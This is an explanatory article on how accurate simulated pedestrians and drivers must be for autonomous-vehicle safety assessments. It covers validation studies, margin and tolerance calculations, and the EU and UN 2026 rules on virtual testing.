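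The FSM avoided every crash but started braking more than two seconds before the human in five events, and once braked for a car two lanes away. An earlier test of both models on ordinary highD traffic had also shown that the FSM brakes for cars that never leave their lane. The CCDM's fault appeared only in the near-crashes. Olleja and colleagues conclude that the models need substantial improvement before they are used in a regulation, and that validation should include near-crashes and compare the timing of braking as well as the number of crashes.

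Three crashes in 24 events are compatible with a true crash rate anywhere from about 3% to 32%. The sample also contains only events that ended without a crash, so even a perfect model of average drivers might crash in some reruns. The CCDM's crashes still count against it, though, because it is supposed to represent a better driver than average.

SHRP2 also identified most events by hard braking, so it mostly misses drivers who saw the cut-in coming and eased off early. For this reason, Olleja and colleagues believe the drivers in their sample were average or somewhat worse. If they are right, a careful driver should have braked earlier than these drivers did, which makes the CCDM's late braking a more serious error and some of the FSM's early braking reasonable.

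### Near-misses produced by a model

Thirty-eight events are few, and some researchers use a model to generate more. *Modeling Vehicle-Type-Specific Pedestrian Crash Avoidance Behavior in Safety-Critical Interactions* (Pu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses 411 dangerous encounters between pedestrians and the AV that recorded the Argoverse 2 dataset, and 2,404 between pedestrians and other vehicles. It counts an encounter as dangerous if a version of TTC that allows for curved paths stayed below 5 seconds for at least one second.

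They trained one simulated pedestrian on each set by trial and error, while the vehicle repeated its recorded path. The pedestrian earned more points for moving at the recorded speed, gained 100 for reaching the destination and lost 200 for a collision. They then placed these pedestrians in front of recorded vehicles at junctions and kept 29,934 dangerous sequences of each kind.

In generated encounters where one party gave way, the pedestrian yielded in 46% of those with the AV and 37% of those with other vehicles. Conflicts, defined as a time to collision below 2 seconds, were also rarer with the AV. When both parties moved faster than 3.5 m/s, 77% of the sequences with the AV became conflicts, compared with 85% for other vehicles. Pu and colleagues conclude that pedestrians are more cautious around AVs.

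The 29,934 generated sequences make this result look more certain than it is, because the model that produced them learned from 411 real encounters. If pedestrians had given way in 46% of 411 independent encounters, the margin of error would be about 5 percentage points. For 29,934 independent encounters it would be 0.6 points, but the generated sequences add no new observations of real pedestrians. Any quirk in the 411 encounters, or in how the model learned from them, carries over to all the generated sequences.

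The generated pedestrians also move faster than the real ones. Real pedestrians in dangerous encounters with the AV moved at 1.08 m/s on average. In the most common group of generated encounters with the AV, they started at 2.0 to 2.5 m/s, which is a jog. When Pu and colleagues put the pedestrian model trained on other vehicles in front of the AV's recorded paths, its average speed was 2.17 m/s with a standard deviation of 3.05, so some of these pedestrians must have been sprinting. Pu and colleagues interpret the higher speed as less caution towards human drivers, but it is at least as likely to result from using the model outside its training data.

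Some of the difference in who gives way may come from the replayed vehicles, which still brake where they braked for the original pedestrians. The researchers chose the collision penalty, so the data can't show how often pedestrians fail to get out of the way. The simplest check on the yielding result would be to count who gave way in the 411 real encounters.

In a second study by the same group, both the driver and the pedestrian can react. Pu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Realistic Safety-Critical Scenarios for Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions*, trained the two together on 336 real conflicts filmed by drone, continued the training in the CARLA simulator, and generated 198,157 encounters with right-turning cars. These matched real encounters more closely than those in the first study. The median of the lowest TTC was 2.01 seconds in both the real and the generated encounters,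 and the quartiles differed by no more than 0.02 seconds. Forty-four people with a background in transport rated videos of the generated encounters as highly as real ones, while CARLA's own traffic scored about 1.6 points lower on a five-point scale.

These checks suggest that the simulated encounters unfold realistically, at least for right turns like the ones filmed, but they don't support any particular crash rate. The generator started pedestrians at random speeds between 1 and 4 m/s, and both samples contain only encounters with a time to collision below 5 seconds, so the match doesn't show how often such encounters happen.

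The share that ended in a collision ranged from 8.3% to 23.5%, depending on how the researchers weighted the rewards for avoiding collisions, reaching the destination and keeping a realistic speed. The weighting they adopted gave the lowest share. Among the 685 SHRP2 cut-ins, 0.4% were crashes. Those cut-ins involved cars, and danger was defined differently, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the generated collisions are far too frequent.

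An engineer can still use the generated encounters to find situations that the AV handles badly. To turn them into a crash rate, the engineer needs to know how often each situation arises on real streets and how often it ends in a collision. If drone recordings showed ten such conflicts per 1,000 hours at a junction, the generated data would predict 0.8 to 2.4 collisions in that time, depending on the reward weights. Only the junction's crash records could narrow that range.

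## How accurate a model must be for a safety assessment

No simulated road user behaves exactly like a real one, so an AV developer has to decide how much error a safety test can tolerate. The tolerable error depends on how close the AV comes to failing the test.

### How a speed error changes the verdict

Suppose a car is 30 metres from a crossing and travelling at 10 m/s, and a pedestrian clears its path after 2.5 seconds. The car arrives after 3 seconds, which leaves a margin of 0.5 seconds. If the simulated car travels at 11 m/s instead, the margin falls to 0.23 seconds, so a 10% error in speed removes more than half of it.

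The effect is so large because the margin M is a small difference between two larger times. For a car at distance d and speed v, and a pedestrian who clears after time t,

$$M = \frac{d}{v} - t, \qquad \frac{\Delta M}{M} \approx -\frac{d/v}{M}\cdot\frac{\Delta v}{v}$$

In the example, d/v is six times the margin, so each 1% of extra speed removes about 6% of the margin. This approximation holds only for small errors. For a 10% error, it gives a loss of 60%, while the exact loss is 55%.

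| Pedestrian clears after | Margin at 10 m/s | Margin at 11 m/s | Share of margin lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 2.0 s | 1.73 s | 14% |
| 2.0 s | 1.0 s | 0.73 s | 27% |
| 2.5 s | 0.5 s | 0.23 s | 55% |
| 2.8 s | 0.2 s | none | all of it (collision) |

The car's displacement error is the same in every row, so it can't show whether the verdict is right. If the test requires a margin of at least 0.4 seconds, the speed error changes the verdict only in the third row.

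In an AV test the car is often the AV itself and the error is in the simulated pedestrian, but the effect is similar. If the pedestrian is walking for the whole 2.5 seconds, a simulated walking speed that is 10% too low increases the clearing time to 2.78 seconds and leaves a margin of 0.22 seconds.

### The direction of the error

Simulated road users who are too cautious can hide faults in the AV. Suppose an AV sometimes recognises pedestrians late, which causes a near-miss in one of every 100 encounters where a pedestrian steps out ahead of it. Real pedestrians step out in 20% of encounters, but the simulated ones do so in only 2%. In 1,000 simulated encounters, 20 pedestrians then step out instead of 200, and the chance of seeing no near-miss is 82% instead of 13%.

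Simulated road users who are too aggressive can make an AV appear to have faults it doesn't have. A car travelling at 10 m/s needs at least 6.25 metres to stop, even if it brakes immediately at 8 m/s², so it will hit a simulated pedestrian who steps out 5 metres ahead. A developer who treats these collisions as the AV's fault may make it brake for everyone standing near a kerb.

So the same result deserves more or less trust depending on which way the model errs.

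| Simulated road users | The AV passes | The AV fails |
|---|---|---|
| Too cautious | weak evidence, since the test may have hidden a fault | strong evidence of a fault |
| Too aggressive | strong evidence for the AV | weak evidence, since no vehicle might have coped |

Making every simulated road user slightly too aggressive does not make a passed test reliable evidence of safety, because the same error can make one test harder and another easier. A simulated pedestrian who walks too fast leaves the AV a larger margin when the pedestrian crosses first, but a smaller one when the AV goes first, because the pedestrian reaches its path sooner.

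Rules about which crashes count can also reverse the effect. Under EU law, an AV must avoid a collision with a vehicle that cuts in only if the time to collision (TTC) at that moment is long enough. For an AV whose occupants are seated and belted, the required values match

$$\text{TTC} = \frac{v_{\text{rel}}}{2\times 6} + 0.1 + \frac{0.3}{2}$$

where v_rel is the closing speed in m/s, 6 m/s² is the AV's assumed braking, 0.1 seconds is its delay before braking and 0.3 seconds is the time the brakes take to reach full force. At a closing speed of 40 km/h the limit is 1.18 seconds, or a gap of about 13 metres. Suppose a real driver cuts in with a gap of 14 metres and the AV hits the car. That is a failure. A simulated driver who cuts in 10% closer leaves 12.6 metres, which is below the limit, so the same crash no longer counts against the AV. Here an aggressive model hides the fault.

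### Setting a tolerance

The developer has to start from a specific claim. "The AV is safe around pedestrians" gives no basis for a tolerance. A usable claim would be that, at zebra crossings on streets with a 30 km/h limit, the AV leaves pedestrians who cross first a post-encroachment time (PET) of less than 0.3 seconds in at most 1% of encounters. (The figures are illustrative.)

The safety claim determines which error measure matters. Post-encroachment time (PET), for example, depends on when the pedestrian sets off and how fast they walk. A simulated pedestrian who is half a metre too far to one side on the crossing barely changes PET, but one who is half a metre behind along the path clears the conflict area about 0.36 seconds late at a normal walking speed. The total displacement error is the same in both cases.

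It is harder to choose the best measure for claims about crashes. In October 2026 the European Commission presented a comparison based on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from SHRP2, the American study of instrumented cars. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle regulations, distance headway separated crashes from normal driving better than time-to-collision (TTC) did. Distance headway scored 0.88 and TTC scored 0.83, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Neither measure is a reliable substitute for crashes.

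The tolerable model error depends on how far the simulated result is from the limit. Suppose the simulated PETs follow a bell curve with an average of 1.3 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.4 seconds, and all of this variation comes from differences between pedestrians. Then 0.6% of encounters fall below 0.3 seconds and the AV passes.

| Error in the simulated pedestrians | Real share of encounters below 0.3 s | Verdict on the AV |
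|---|---|---|
| none | 0.6% | pass |
| they clear 0.1 s too early on average | 1.2% | fail |
| their clearing times vary too little (0.40 s instead of 0.44 s) | 1.2% | fail |
| both | 2.0% | fail |

If the spread is right, the average can be wrong by at most 0.07 seconds before the true verdict on this claim changes. If the average PET were 2 seconds, the tolerance would be almost 0.8 seconds.

The tolerance also determines how many recordings the developer needs. With a standard deviation of 0.4 seconds, an average over n pedestrians has a 95% margin of error of 1.96 × 0.4/√n seconds. Reducing that to 0.07 seconds takes about 125 recorded encounters. The 34 encounters that Wang, Dogar and Markkula used in Leeds would give a margin of 0.13 seconds, too wide to check this claim.

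This calculation assumes a bell curve, but real behaviour may include more extreme cases than the curve predicts. Estimating the 1% directly from recordings, to within a fifth of its value, would take 96 encounters below 0.3 seconds, or about 9,600 encounters in all. Few developers will have that many recordings of one kind of crossing, so they should at least repeat the calculation with other distributions and check whether the conclusion changes.

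### Carrying the uncertainty into the result

If the developer has only the 34 encounters and finds no difference between the simulated and recorded averages, the true average could still be up to 0.13 seconds higher or lower than the simulated one. The share of encounters below 0.3 seconds would then lie between 0.2% and 1.5%. The best estimate is 0.6%, but the range extends past 1%, so the simulation does not support the claim.

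More rollouts will not narrow this range, because the uncertainty comes from having recorded too few pedestrians. The developer can record more, make the AV leave a larger margin, or make a weaker claim, for instance by limiting the AV to a lower speed near crossings.

Real models have many uncertain parameters, so the developer usually can't calculate their effect on the test result with one formula. A practical method is to draw a few hundred parameter sets that fit the recordings about equally well, run the full test with each one, and report the range of results. That range should also include results from parameters borrowed from another city, because fitted values differ so much between sites.

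The form of the model adds uncertainty that varying one model's parameters cannot reveal. If the AV's results differ between kinds of traffic model, as planner rankings have, the developer should rely on the least favourable result unless there is a good reason to reject the model that produced it.

### What the EU rules require

In the EU, an authority must approve a vehicle type before the manufacturer can sell it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the approval conditions for fully automated vehicles in three uses: transport within a predefined area, travel between fixed hubs, and automated valet parking.

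For approval, the authority must conduct or witness a minimum set of physical tests, as far as they apply to the places and conditions the vehicle is built for. The tests include situations where pedestrians and cyclists cross in front of the vehicle and where cars cut in. Simulation cannot replace these tests, but manufacturers may use it as supporting evidence, especially for situations that are hard to create on a track or road.

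Simulation matters because physical tests cover far fewer situations than the vehicle will meet. The regulation suggests a target of one death per 10 million hours of operation, although manufacturers may justify a different one. Demonstrating that rate on the road would take 30 million hours without a death, according to Kalra and Paddock's formula.

A separate part of the regulation covers the virtual toolchain, which is the full set of simulation tools. Its requirements largely match the method described above, and they include a "simulation handbook" written by the manufacturer.

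| Step | What the manufacturer must document |
|---|---|
| State the claim | the test objective, and the scope and limits of the simulation |
| Choose the measure | the measures used for validation (speed, TTC and the start of braking are among the examples), and an analysis of which parameters affect the result most |
| Set the tolerance | why the difference between simulation and reality is acceptable for the test objective |
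| Carry the uncertainty through | the uncertainty in the data, the parameters and the form of the model, and its effect on the result |

The manufacturer must add a safety margin that depends on that uncertainty. Under the regulation, manufacturers should also distinguish uncertainty that they can only estimate, such as natural variation between pedestrians, from uncertainty that more knowledge would reduce. Models with built-in randomness must be able to repeat a run exactly, so that an engineer can examine a particular collision. Manufacturers should compare different modelling approaches where possible.

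These requirements are sensible, but they apply to every kind of simulation, from tyres to cameras. Simulated road users appear in the validation rules only as "road user interaction", one example of what an environment model may contain. Nothing requires the manufacturer to show whether its simulated pedestrians are too cautious or too aggressive.

The regulation sets no numerical accuracy threshold for simulated road users, such as how closely their speeds, gaps or crash rates must match recorded ones. It does give numbers for the situations the AV must handle. For example, an AV travelling at up to 60 km/h must avoid hitting an unobstructed pedestrian crossing at up to 5 km/h or a cyclist crossing at up to 15 km/h. When it turns into or across traffic with priority, it must leave enough time for a driver who reacts after 1.5 seconds and brakes at 3 m/s².

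These figures would be a poor model of real people. Five km/h is 1.39 m/s, barely above the average desired speed of 1.34 m/s in Helbing and Molnár's pedestrian model, so a simulation in which nobody walks faster would leave out a large share of real pedestrians. The regulation calls for manufacturers to support their own assumptions with evidence, such as data collection and evaluations of realistic driving behaviour.

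As another safeguard, manufacturers must report every year after approval on how their vehicles perform and show that the record is consistent with the earlier assessment. If the simulation hid a common fault, the fault should appear in these reports, but only after the vehicles are on the road.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended the rules in March 2026. It added requirements for valet parking, a step towards lifting the limit of 1,500 vehicles per type per year for that use. It left the part on virtual toolchains unchanged.

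### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum in Geneva adopted the first global rules for fully automated vehicles. It adopted the same requirements under two treaties, the 1958 and 1998 agreements (The Straits Times, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, 2026). Countries in the 1958 agreement recognise one another's approvals. The United States, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 agreement, which does not provide for mutual recognition.

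Neither version binds manufacturers yet. The United Nations (2026) notified the members of the 1958 agreement on 30 July that the new UN Regulation No. 185 will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, so it should enter into force around 30 January 2027. The version under the 1998 agreement, a global technical regulation, takes effect only through national law. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the American road safety agency, explains that a country may decide against incorporating it, in which case it gives its reasons in writing.

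The rules centre on a safety case, which the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. Manufacturers have to combine simulation, track tests and road tests. An amendment proposed for the June vote requires them to document each simulation toolchain's scope and identify its limitations, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

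As in the EU, the draft appears to set no numerical accuracy threshold. London's *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement* reports that the draft has no such threshold and mandates no level of fidelity, but asks for quality in proportion to the risk. London works for rFpro, which sells simulation software and gains from stricter requirements, so there is little reason to suspect that the article understates them. In March, a co-chair of the drafting group explained that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026).

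That guidance document is meant to explain how to apply the rules, including those on the credibility of simulations, but it isn't final. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) lists a revised text for discussion in November 2026 and possible adoption in March 2027, so the regulation will probably enter into force before its guidance is adopted. A parallel effort to extend virtual testing to other vehicle rules had also not settled the main questions of uncertainties, safety margins and credibility levels after a workshop in May, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing* (2026).

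### Should regulators fix a threshold?

A fixed threshold might require simulated pedestrians to clear the road within 0.2 seconds of real ones on average. The best argument for a fixed threshold is that without one, a manufacturer can choose its tolerance after seeing the results. An authority also can't easily tell which of two simulations is better when their handbooks use different measures and tolerances.

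Some manufacturers also want more clarity. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and AV developers in the United States, complained in comments on the draft UN rules that the simulation provisions set no clear benchmark for "sufficient" validation and could create an open-ended duty to test. American law requires vehicle safety standards to be objective and measurable because manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The Alliance also complained that the provisions are too prescriptive about process, even covering the qualifications of individual staff. A manufacturer can reasonably make both complaints if it prefers a measurable target to supervision of how it works.

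The main argument against a fixed threshold is that an error that is harmless in one test can change the conclusion of another. In the zebra-crossing example, an average error of 0.2 seconds would be acceptable if the average PET were 2 seconds, but nearly three times too large if it were 1.3 seconds. A threshold strict enough for the closest cases would rule out simulations that are useful elsewhere, and a lenient one would let manufacturers call a model validated when it can't support their claim.

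Publishing a numerical accuracy requirement also encourages manufacturers to tune their models to it, as researchers have already done with Waymo's realism score. The number can also be wrong, just as the fixed thresholds in one of UN Regulation 157's driver models proved wrong in sudden cut-ins.

The case against a universal error limit is stronger than the case for one, but it doesn't justify leaving everything to the manufacturer. Regulators could instead limit the model's uncertainty to a fixed share of the distance between the simulated result and the safety limit, such as half. In the zebra-crossing example, the best estimate is 0.6% and the safety limit is 1%, so the upper end of the uncertainty range would have to stay below about 0.8%. That would take roughly 400 recorded encounters. An AV with a larger safety margin would need fewer, which would give the manufacturer a reason to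 build a safer vehicle as well as a better model.

A ratio works only if the manufacturer estimates the uncertainty honestly, because leaving out a source of error makes the test easier to pass. Authorities could guard against this by requiring manufacturers to register the claim, the measure and the tolerance before validation starts, and by testing the model on recordings the manufacturer has never seen. A few fixed limits also make sense where they don't depend on the claim, such as a ban on simulated braking that no real car could achieve.
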